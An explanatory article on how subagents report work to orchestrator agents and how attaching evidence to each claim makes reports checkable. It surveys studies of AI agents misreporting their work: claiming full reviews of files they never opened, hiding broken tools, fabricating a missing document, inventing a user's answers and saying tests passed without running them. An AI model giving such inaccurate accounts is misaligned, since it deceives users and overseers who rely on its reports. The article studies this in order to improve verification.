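# Evidence-carrying reports from subagents to orchestrators

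## What is an evidence-carrying report?

An evidence-carrying report is a message that one AI agent returns to another at the end of a delegated job. Every statement in it comes with something the recipient can check, such as a sentence from the source, the exact change to a file, or a command and its output. The usual alternative is a short summary in the agent's own words. The agent that delegated the job usually sees nothing else of the work, so it depends on this summary, which is sometimes wrong.

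### Agents and their working memory

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent is such a model with access to tools, which are programs that search the web, read and edit files, or run commands. *How the agent loop works*, from the developer documentation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how an agent runs. The model receives a prompt and either answers or makes a tool call, which is a request to run a particular program with particular inputs. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, executes every call and adds the result to the conversation for the model to respond to. This cycle repeats until the model produces text with no tool call.

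The documentation gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests, and ends with "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The test output, the file contents and the edit are all in the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, but not in the closing message. The message is true, but an agent that never reran the tests could have written the same words.

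Models read and write text in tokens, chunks about the size of a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Tokens* splits the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." into five of them. Everything a model can refer to, including its own reply, must fit in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory. Most current Claude models have a window of 1 million tokens. Tool results count toward the limit, so a long test log takes up as much space as instructions of the same length. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, well before it reaches the limit.

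### Delegation and return

Dividing work among several agents means each context window has less to hold. The orchestrator is the agent that divides a task, delegates the parts and combines what comes back. A subagent does one of the parts in its own context window, and the message it returns when it stops is its report. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses.

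Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains that Claude's Research feature works this way. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and creates subagents, giving each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. The subagents search the web in parallel and return findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to send out more subagents. In one test, Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found them by splitting the list among subagents, while a single agent searching step by step failed.

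Once the lead agent has enough information, it passes the documents and the research report to a separate citation agent, which finds the passages that support each statement. This helps people who read the finished report, but it comes too late to help the lead agent, which has already used the subagents' findings to decide what to look into and when to stop.

Orchestrators and subagents exchange little information. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation or tool results, so the orchestrator has to include any necessary file paths, error messages or earlier decisions in the prompt. The subagent's tool calls and results are not passed back, and "only its final message returns to the parent", so a subagent can read dozens of files and return a single paragraph. As a security measure, the harness scans that paragraph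 for text that imitates system instructions, but this scan does not check whether the paragraph is accurate.

OpenAI's *Subagents*, the equivalent page for the coding agent Codex, also advises returning summaries instead of raw output, because exploration notes, test logs and error traces bury the useful information in the main conversation. This advice is sound for saving context, but an orchestrator that sees only the summary cannot tell from it whether the work took place. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that what agents did is often not obvious from their final response. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers.

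### Seventeen call sites, or twenty-three lines

A small case comes from *Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did*, a chapter of an online book of advice on working with coding agents. It concerns an old function named `legacyAuthorize`, which someone wants to replace. To do that safely they need to know every call site, meaning every place in the code that calls the function. A subagent reports that all 17 call sites are in the folder src/auth/ and that they are "trivially migratable". The recipient then runs one line:

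`grep -rn legacyAuthorize src/ | wc -l`

The first half prints every line under src/ that contains the name, and the second half counts those lines. The answer is 23.

The book concludes that the agent missed six call sites, probably because its search was case-sensitive and some of the code spells the name `LegacyAuthorize`. But the book's own search is also case-sensitive and would have skipped the same spellings. The book's search also counts lines rather than calls, so it includes the line that defines the function and any line that imports it or mentions it in a comment. The six extra lines could all be missed calls, or none of them could be. The search shows only that the subagent's number differs from the result of the most obvious way to count, and nothing in the report helps explain why.

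Suppose the subagent had attached its search command and the output. When grep searches more than one file with the `-n` option, it puts the file path and line number before each match. The orchestrator could then count the matches, see which folder each one is in, and separate calls from imports and comments. If the subagent had searched only src/auth/, the orchestrator could see from the command that the search didn't support the word "all".

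With the bare report, the orchestrator can either believe the number or redo the search. Redoing it is easy here, since anyone who knows the function's name can write the command. If the subagent had instead spent half an hour tracing calls through several programs, the orchestrator could not redo the work so easily.

### Claim, evidence, pointer, check

A claim is one statement in a report that can be true or false on its own. Yang and colleagues use nearly the same definition, "a checkable statement". The subagent's sentence about `legacyAuthorize` contains three claims: there are 17 call sites, they are all in src/auth/, and each is easy to migrate. Search output is direct evidence about the number and location, but it doesn't show that migration is easy, which the subagent concluded from the code.

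Evidence is material that comes with a claim and that someone other than the claim's author can check. A pointer is a short reference to evidence stored elsewhere, such as a web address, a file path with a line number, or the identifier of a saved log. In Anthropic's Research system, subagents can save large pieces of work to outside storage and pass back "lightweight references", so the lead agent does not have to copy the whole text through its own context.

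To check a claim against its evidence, a program, model or person must determine whether the evidence is genuine and whether it supports the claim. A quotation can appear in the source and still be about something else. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system for checking claims about agents' recorded runs. The system rejects a claim if a check fails, and a passed check verifies the claim "only if the claim states exactly the fact tested". By that rule, the book's command verifies the claim that 23 lines under src/ contain the string `legacyAuthorize`, but not the claim that the function has 23 call sites.

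### Why a check can cost less than the work

The main reason to attach evidence to a report is to reduce the work of checking it, since an orchestrator that had to redo every search would gain nothing by delegating. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) gives examples of how much the effort of checking can differ from the effort of solving. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A report without evidence is most like the essay, because each of its plausible statements needs a separate search to check.

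Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing material beforehand. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases lets someone check code without reading it. Evidence can make a single claim easier to check in the same way. A subagent that has read forty web pages to find one figure has the source page and sentence in its context and can cite them in a line or two. If it leaves them out, the orchestrator has to repeat the reading to check the figure.

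One problem is that a subagent selects the evidence for its own claims, whereas an answer key comes from someone other than the student. A long-standing approach in computer science is to require evidence that no wrong answer could have. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes the user of an ordinary program as "at the mercy of the program" because the user puts in *x*, gets back *y*, and cannot tell whether *y* is right. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness *w*, and a separate checker accepts *y* only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*.

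Their first example is the problem of deciding whether every point in a network can be colored red or green so that each link joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program returns only yes or no. A certifying program that answers yes also returns the coloring, and the checker tests it on every link. If it answers no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of links. Colors cannot alternate around an odd loop, so the loop proves that no such coloring exists. The user does not need to know how the program found the loop, or even that every network without a coloring has one.

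A failed check is less informative, because it doesn't show whether the answer is wrong or only the witness is. Similarly, an orchestrator that cannot find a quotation in the cited source should not rely on the claim, but the claim may still be true.

### Proof-carrying code

The closest ancestor of the evidence-carrying report is proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee proposed it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) as a way for the kernel of an operating system, its most privileged part, to safely run code from an untrusted source at full speed. A digital signature would show who had produced the code, but even trustworthy people make mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) develops the theory in more detail.

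The recipient, or code consumer, first publishes a safety policy that formally states which operations a program may perform and under what conditions. For example, the policy may allow a program to read only from valid memory addresses. A mechanical procedure computes a logical formula, the verification condition, from the program's instructions and the policy. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. The code producer finds a proof and ships it with the program. The consumer recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof proves it. If the check succeeds, the consumer can run the program repeatedly without monitoring it.

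The consumer computes the formula itself, so a producer cannot pass the check with a valid proof of an easier formula. If someone alters the code or the proof, the check normally fails, and in the few cases where it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The consumer therefore has to trust only its own policy and its own checker, and Necula reports that even a naive implementation of the proof-checking rules takes only a couple of pages of code. Necula and Lee found that small programs that filter network traffic needed to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The producer had the harder job of generating the proofs.

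In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents write all the code and proofs for programs that check the answers of automated solvers. Because any agent may be wrong or may game its objective, a small kernel inside the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks every theorem. People still have to review the specifications, because the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong specification.

Most delegated work has no such specification. An orchestrator cannot compute what would prove the sentence "the regulator fined the company in March". Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tries to show only that an output meets a stated specification, not that it is true of the world, because truth about the world "requires a formalization of the world". A quotation shows that a source contains certain words, but the source may be mistaken. A test log shows that certain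 tests passed once, on whatever version of the code existed then.

Logs and quotations are also easier to fake than a proof, which is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it. A subagent can type "3 passed" without running anything, so a reader has to know where a log came from before giving it much weight.

The orchestrator has to use judgment even when a log is genuine and complete. If the subagent had attached every line of its search for `legacyAuthorize`, the log would show where the name occurs but miss code that calls the function under another name. The orchestrator would still have to decide whether a text search is enough evidence to delete the function.

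## How often do agents' reports misstate the work behind them?

Published figures range from under 2% of coding sessions to about 80% of unfinished reviews. Most of that spread comes from what each team counted and which tasks it studied. The studies below examine reports that agents wrote for people. Yang and colleagues list reports from subagents to orchestrators among the open questions.

### Reviews that skipped files

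*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* provides the most exact measurement. It introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five long file-review tasks. Agents audit a billing service, review a server configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, plan a software team's next round of work, or check a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task has 100 to 519 files, all of which fit in the context window of every proprietary model in the study. Nothing in the setup is broken or missing, and the prompt asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

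Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched each transcript for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines had reached the agent's context. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each of those 774 reports with the list of untouched files. It classified 409 reports (52.8%) as explicitly claiming a complete review, 213 (27.5%) as omitting the untouched files, and 152 (19.6%) as disclosing them. The researchers call the first two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

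In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 files "in full" when it had opened only one. Omissions can be harder to catch than false claims. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. But compiling a file does not put its contents in the model's context, and the agent did not mention that it had opened only 136 of the modules.

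The researchers also planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The difference comes mostly from what the agents had read. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to identify it had reached their context, and only 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. However, readers of those reports knew that someone still had to review the rest.

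These rates apply to demanding tasks, which the researchers designed to require thorough reading because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the tasks mostly by testing Claude Opus. The generous standard, however, misses some false claims. GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the researchers counted that run as complete. The judge model gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of the incomplete runs. On the rest, its verdicts usually differed over whether a report had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap, a distinction that does not affect the 80.4%.

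### What changed when agents had to delegate

In a separate experiment, the same researchers gave the five tasks to three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. They told each agent either to use subagents for substantive parts of the work and combine the findings itself, or to do everything alone. Each model did each task 20 times under each instruction, for a total of 1,200 runs, and the transcripts confirm that the agents followed the instructions.

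Delegation produced better reviews. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, out of 600 under each instruction.

Agents with subagents, however, admitted the gap in only 12 of their 195 incomplete reviews, compared with 66 of 342 for agents working alone. The misleading share therefore rose from 80.7% without subagents to 93.8% with them. Explicit claims of a complete review fell from 207 to 98, but silent omissions rose from 69 to 85. Nearly all of the change came from the Claude models, because the GPT models rarely admitted a gap under either instruction.

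A user would still have done better with delegation, since misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 and the reviews caught more defects. But a user who received an incomplete review was less likely to get a warning. The comparison between the two sets of incomplete reviews is also rough, because delegation changed which reviews ended up incomplete and Claude Opus 5 contributed only six to the delegated set.

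The experiment cannot show whether the subagents or the orchestrator left out the warnings. The researchers counted a file as touched if either the orchestrator or a subagent had read it, and they judged only the final report to the user. A subagent may have disclosed that it skipped twenty files, and the orchestrator may have left that out. Or the subagent may have claimed to have read everything, and the orchestrator may have repeated the claim because nothing in its context contradicted it.

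*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, as stating that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The quoted sentence gives no rate. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In other 2026 system cards, Anthropic scores Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on "false completion claims", and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehavior seen in GPT-5.6's coding work.

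An agent can also turn another agent's tentative claim into a statement of fact. Yang and colleagues describe an agent investigating why an app played no sound. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data" and that this caused the silence. Nothing in the record had identified that component as the cause.

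### Real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 recorded sessions of ordinary coding. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce, the AI research organization that ran the study. Claude Opus 5 read the transcripts and flagged "overselling", meaning that the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better verified than the transcript supports.

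The judge could mark a case as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as inventing test results, or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live because of a false assurance. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. By this definition, 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions contained severe overselling.

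In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned feature and record the answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up a choice for each one and saved these choices as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" even though the linked page was behind a login that the agent could not get past. When milder cases are included, the share rises to 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions.

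The table sets these rates beside those from OverclaimBench and the 37% that Yang and colleagues found in a sample of reports.

| Study | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | False claim of a complete review, or silence about the gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| OverclaimBench | False claim of a complete review, or silence about the gap | All reviews | 54.6% |
| OverclaimBench | False claim of a complete review | All reviews | 35.9% |
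| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | SWE-chat reports | 37.2% |
| Transluce | Overselling of any severity | SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Overselling of any severity | Transluce's own sessions | 5.7% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% |

Much of the difference between 80% and 2% comes from what each figure counts. The 80.4% figure excludes agents that finished their review and includes reports that misled only by omission. The 1.8% figure excludes false statements that were neither flagrant nor costly. It would often leave out a false claim to have read a file, even though such a claim could lead an orchestrator to end a line of work too early.

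The methods also differ. OverclaimBench has an exact list of the files each agent should have read, so a program can find any that the agent missed. Real sessions usually have no such list, and Transluce reports that omissions were harder to catch than active misbehavior because the judge had to check the whole transcript to confirm that something was missing. The Transluce judge also treated unclear cases as not severe.

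The similarity of the three rates (35.9%, 37.2% and 34.7%) does not show that the studies agree. OverclaimBench tests for one particular false claim on five difficult tasks, while the other two studies cover every kind of claim. Those two also draw on the same collection of sessions, so neither independently confirms the other. Developers have to opt in to SWE-chat, which makes its users unrepresentative. Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for more than three quarters of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce checked for overselling, and it is older than most of the models in OverclaimBench.

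Yang and colleagues also sorted false claims by type, using 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request had not changed. Misreported observations, such as a wrong count or a misread test result, made up only 13%. The sample favors mistakes that users noticed, so it may underrepresent misreported observations, because users are less likely to notice a slightly wrong count than a broken feature.

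### Impossible tasks and small ones

Subagents sometimes receive a job they cannot do because a file is missing or a tool is broken. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, built 200 such tasks and gave them to 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. They call a report deceptive if it indicates success when the transcript shows failure, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

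When the tool for reading a file was broken, the models answered without disclosing the failure in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In another set of tasks, the agent had to download a document that did not exist and then work with it. On average, the models hid the failed download in 60.7% of these cases, and in 45% they made up the document and saved it under the requested name without disclosing this. An orchestrator that checked only whether the file existed would not have detected the fabrication.

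Guo and colleagues then varied the instructions for three of the models. Many tasks had required answers in a set format, such as a choice from a list. When they removed this requirement, the rate of hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Orchestrators often impose formats on their subagents, as the lead agent in Anthropic's Research system does, and a format with no place for "I could not open the file" may encourage guessing. Telling the models not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced hidden failures, but the rate still ranged from 25% to 50% across the three models.

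These tasks show what agents do after something has gone wrong, but not how often that happens. At the other extreme, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on small repositories, each with a one-line instruction and a tempting shortcut. Most combinations never took the shortcut and then claimed the job was done, and the two worst did so twice in 12 runs. Twelve runs is a small sample, and an agent that misreported one job in ten would still have a clean record more than a quarter of the time. Still, the result fits with the others, because doing a small job takes an agent little more effort than claiming to have done it.

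### What short reports leave out

A report can also be accurate but contain little information about the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with their tool-call logs in SWE-chat sessions. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. The researchers then gave a model only the message and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands. The lists scored an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, losing points for both missed and invented actions.

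The 9.4% reflects the length of reports more than their honesty. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so such a report could score no higher than about 7%, however well the agent wrote it. A sentence such as "I read all the configuration files" would get credit for only one file.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the claims were true, but that part of the study failed. They had a model decide whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand and agreed with only 56% of them. The model was too lenient, accepting 67% of the claims while the human coder accepted 36%. In one message, an agent wrote "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. The researchers sensibly draw no conclusion from the overall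 rate, but the failure is a reason for caution when an orchestrator uses another model to check its subagents' claims.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, used a better test of what a reader can learn from an agent's reports. They wrote 4,799 questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and what risks remained, from the transcripts of 37 coding tasks. A model scored 92.7% with the full record, but 52.0% with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports up to that point. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could have supplied the missing information, but a reader has to know what to ask.

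Even on the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, readers of the reports scored 57.1% at the end of the work, compared with 91.9% for readers of the full record. In one session, an agent working on the web framework Django noticed that its change could cause a server error in certain setups when someone changed their password and then used another device. The agent's progress reports did not explain when this would happen.

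Many of the questions concern details that an orchestrator might never need, so Xu and colleagues had two models pick out the questions that mattered for supervising the work. The gap on those questions was still 36 points. Human annotators found that more than half of the information readers lacked was in the reports, but stated too vaguely to answer the questions. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact did not measurably help readers, but adding supporting evidence from the record raised scores by 19 points compared with the bare mention. The researchers chose that evidence knowing the correct answers, so a subagent that has to guess what its orchestrator will want to know would probably raise scores by less.

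### Possible causes

The leading hypothesis is that training rewards agents for looking successful. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that if the grader cannot tell whether the work was done, a report that admits to forty unread files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. Training could also cause the problem without fooling any grader. If the practice tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, training would never have taught them the difference between doing the work and claiming to have done it. False claims would then appear only on longer jobs. The researchers tested neither explanation.

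Some indirect evidence suggests that models trained to admit failure may learn to do so mainly in situations like the ones they practiced. OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 never hid its failure to download a document that did not exist, and they think this training is probably the reason. But GPT-5 did hide the failure in 72.5% of the tasks where it lacked a download tool. The later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews.

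Guo and colleagues suggest a simpler contributing cause. A tool failure often reaches the model as one short line of text with no instruction about what to do next, so the model may treat it as minor and continue.

Some false reports may also be honest mistakes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. They do not know why, but an agent that wrote its summary partly from its plan would report planned steps as finished even with no incentive to mislead. They also note that agents may well have believed some of the unsupported claims.

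Why a report is wrong affects how much an orchestrator gains by asking for evidence. A subagent that has lost track of its work may discover the mistake when it looks for a test log to attach and finds none, but one trained to look successful may be more likely to fabricate a log.

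## What should each claim in a report come with?

For each claim, an orchestrator needs something to check it against and an indication of what kind of check it needs. In practice, this takes about six fields.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that can be true or false on its own |
| Kind | Observed, inferred or not checked |
| Evidence | A quotation, a diff or some output, or a pointer to one |
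| Method | The command, search or page visit that produced the evidence |
| Version or time | The commit the claim refers to, or when the subagent read the page |
| Premises | For an inferred claim, the other claims it rests on |

No standard list exists, and published formats only partly overlap. *Sequential subagents*, a set of university teaching slides, has the subagent fill in a short JSON record with a claim, the file lines that support it, the commands the subagent ran and any open questions. *Subagent Roles and Output Contracts*, the documentation of a workflow for coding agents, requires a tag on every claim to show whether it rests on the code, an outside source or an assumption. It also asks for a file path and line number instead of a vague reference such as "somewhere in the codebase". Yang and colleagues suggest that any claim of success should name the version it concerns,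 the conditions under which the agent checked it, the supporting record and what remains unverified.

### The call-site report, written out

With these fields, the subagent's report on `legacyAuthorize` might look like this. The details are hypothetical, and in this version the subagent's 17 and the book's 23 are both correct.

```
Task: find every call to legacyAuthorize and say whether each one
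can move to the new function, authorize.
Version: commit 4e1f9a2, no uncommitted changes.
```

1. OBSERVED: 23 lines under src/ contain the name, in any capitalization.
   Method: grep -rni legacyauthorize src/
   Evidence: logs/search-1.txt

2. OBSERVED: All 23 lines are in files under src/auth/.
   Evidence: logs/search-1.txt

3. INFERRED: 17 of the 23 lines are calls.
   Rests on: 1
   Reason: the other six are the definition (legacy.ts:12), four imports
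   (login.ts:3, session.ts:2, roles.ts:5, admin.ts:1) and a comment
   (roles.ts:40).

4. OBSERVED: authorize takes the same two arguments as legacyAuthorize.
   Evidence: src/auth/legacy.ts:12, src/auth/authorize.ts:8

5. INFERRED: Changing the name is enough to migrate each call.
   Rests on: 3, 4

6. NOT CHECKED: whether code outside src/ calls the function, whether any
   code calls it under another name, and whether the tests pass afterward.
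```

The orchestrator can check claims 1 and 2 by opening the saved output or rerunning the command on the same commit. Claim 3 explains the gap between 17 and 23, and the orchestrator can check it by reading 23 lines. Claim 5 replaces "trivially migratable", and the orchestrator can see how little evidence supports it. Two functions can take the same arguments but behave differently, for example if one returns "false" where the other stops with an error. Claim 6 lists what to investigate before deleting the old function.

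Without the method and version fields, an agent can draw a false claim from genuine evidence. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran a code checker called Biome and filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". The agent saw only "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." Biome can print that line alongside errors, and a later run found a formatting error. An orchestrator could have seen from the command that the agent had filtered the output. In another session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed on the previous version, and the new one had not started. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims in the study, 12 credited one version with work or results that belonged to another.

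Agents also tend to report only what a form asks for. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents tasks they could not finish without outside help, along with a form for requesting it. The form asked about the obstacle, the evidence for it, the agent's attempts to get past it, the help needed and when work could resume, but did not explicitly ask how far the agent's own work had got. A judge model rated 3,149 completed forms. More than 99% fully described the obstacle, the request and the condition for resuming, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had done and verified. The researchers recommend asking for that account directly.

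### Observed and inferred claims

An observed claim restates what a tool or source returned, so the orchestrator can check it against the record, often with a program. An inferred claim is a conclusion the subagent drew from its observations, and it can be wrong even when all of them are accurate. The orchestrator therefore has to check both the observations and the reasoning that led from them to the conclusion. Checking the reasoning usually takes judgment.

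In the collection by Yang and colleagues, 42 of the 339 claims were faulty technical explanations. Of those, 25, including the claim about the silent audio component, presented a cause as established when the evidence did not isolate it. If such a claim were labeled "inferred", the orchestrator would know that no log contains the answer, though the label would not make the claim correct.

*The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article about the cost of running several coding agents, shows a person making the distinction. An orchestrator had concluded that its repeated status checks cost more than the duplicated work of four agents. The author accepts the saved transcripts and timings as real but treats the cost ranking as a hypothesis, because there was no record of each call's cost.

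An "observed" claim can still be false, because agents also misread what their tools return. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs back to the original error. Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to cause a visible problem, compared with 5 for fabricated facts. The comparison included only ten misreadings, but the difference is plausible because a misread result comes from a real tool call and may look sound to anyone who checks only that the call took place.

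### Borderline cases

A workable test for an observed claim is whether a reader could reach it from the evidence without assuming anything else. Paraphrases often fail this test. If a source states that a company agreed to pay a regulator $2 million, "The company agreed to pay $2 million" is an observed claim, but "The regulator fined the company $2 million" is an inferred one, because the payment could have been a settlement without a fine. If the subagent attaches the original sentence, the orchestrator can find it in the source and judge the paraphrase against it.

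A count is observed if a program did the counting. If the model counted the items or decided which ones qualified, the count is better treated as inferred. In the call-site report, grep found the 23 lines, but the subagent decided which of them were calls. Models can also get simple arithmetic wrong. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added four items to a list of six and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14.

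"The tests pass" is an observation if it means that a named command reported no failures on a named commit, and an inference if it means that the feature works. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. They suggest reporting the observation, that the mock test succeeded, and replacing the inference with a note that startup in the real program still needs to be checked.

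Claims that something is absent need similar care. An agent can observe that a search returned nothing, but "no call sites remain" follows only if the search was the right one. *Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did* points out that a search with a typo also returns nothing.

A claim can be inferred even when the inference is so safe that labeling it seems pedantic. In one session, an agent ran `npm install`, which downloads the packages a JavaScript project needs, and reported that the command had created a file called package-lock.json. The file had not existed before, the command succeeded, and npm normally creates it. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim, but their automated detector flagged it because the agent had never looked for the file. The claim is inferred by the test above, though the label is not a criticism. Listing the folder's contents would make it an observed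 claim with almost no effort.

### What an inferred claim inherits

The case for an inferred claim is no stronger than its weakest premise and is usually weaker. Suppose a conclusion needs five premises, each with a 95% chance of being true. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77% (0.95^5). Otherwise, it can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed rules for checking what agents pass to each other, notes that independence is unrealistic because later agents build on earlier agents' output. An early mistake can therefore spread into many claims that appear to support one another.

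The "rests on" field shows which claims a mistake affects. If the search behind claim 1 turned out to have skipped a folder, claims 3 and 5 would lose their support but claim 4 would not. Claims 3 and 5 might still be true, but the orchestrator could no longer rely on them.

An orchestrator can also drop the label when it passes a claim on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether attached fields keep claims from changing. They took claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted and sent them through chains of five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. When the agents passed on only text, an automated comparison found that 62.7% of the final claims still meant the same as the original in chains that used a single model, and 31.3% did in a chain of five different models. When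 each claim traveled with fields for its support status, source, evidence and history, the figures rose to 97.0% and 95.7%, respectively.

The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and one of them kept all the fields intact in only 64.6% of its outputs in the mixed chain. The agents with fields also returned the claim in its own slot instead of in free text, which may have encouraged them to copy it. The experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of being told that a claim was unsupported. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) proposes a similar set of fields and adds an instruction for the receiver to treat the claim as a hypothesis to test.

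### Source information and judgment in intelligence analysis

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires a similar separation in US intelligence reports. Analysts must distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. A judgment is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions, while an assumption is something supposed in order to frame or support an argument. When an assumption is central to the argument or fills a gap in the information, the analyst should state it and explain what would change if it were wrong.

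The directive also distinguishes how likely an event is ("very likely") from how good the basis for the judgment is ("high confidence"), and analysts must not combine the two in one sentence.

Stating assumptions is the most useful addition for subagents. Claim 5 in the call-site report depends on the two functions behaving alike when they receive the same arguments, but this is not among its listed premises. An analyst following the directive would have to write this assumption down, and an orchestrator that saw it could test it. Policymakers usually cannot inspect the sources behind an intelligence report, so they depend on its labels more than an orchestrator that can open the log does.

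### Pramana's four kinds of claim

In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) proposes a format that attaches a record to every important claim an agent makes, so that an auditor can repeat the check later. Every record includes the claim, which of four types it belongs to, which agent made it and when. A measurement also needs its value, unit, method, source and uncertainty, and a citation needs the source's address, the exact excerpt and the time of retrieval.

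| Type | What it rests on | Check | What can run the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | An observation or a structured record | Fetch the record and compare the values | A program |
| Citation | An authoritative source | Fetch the source and look for the excerpt | A program |
| Inference | Earlier claims | Apply the stated rule to the premises again | A program if the rule is formal, otherwise a model |
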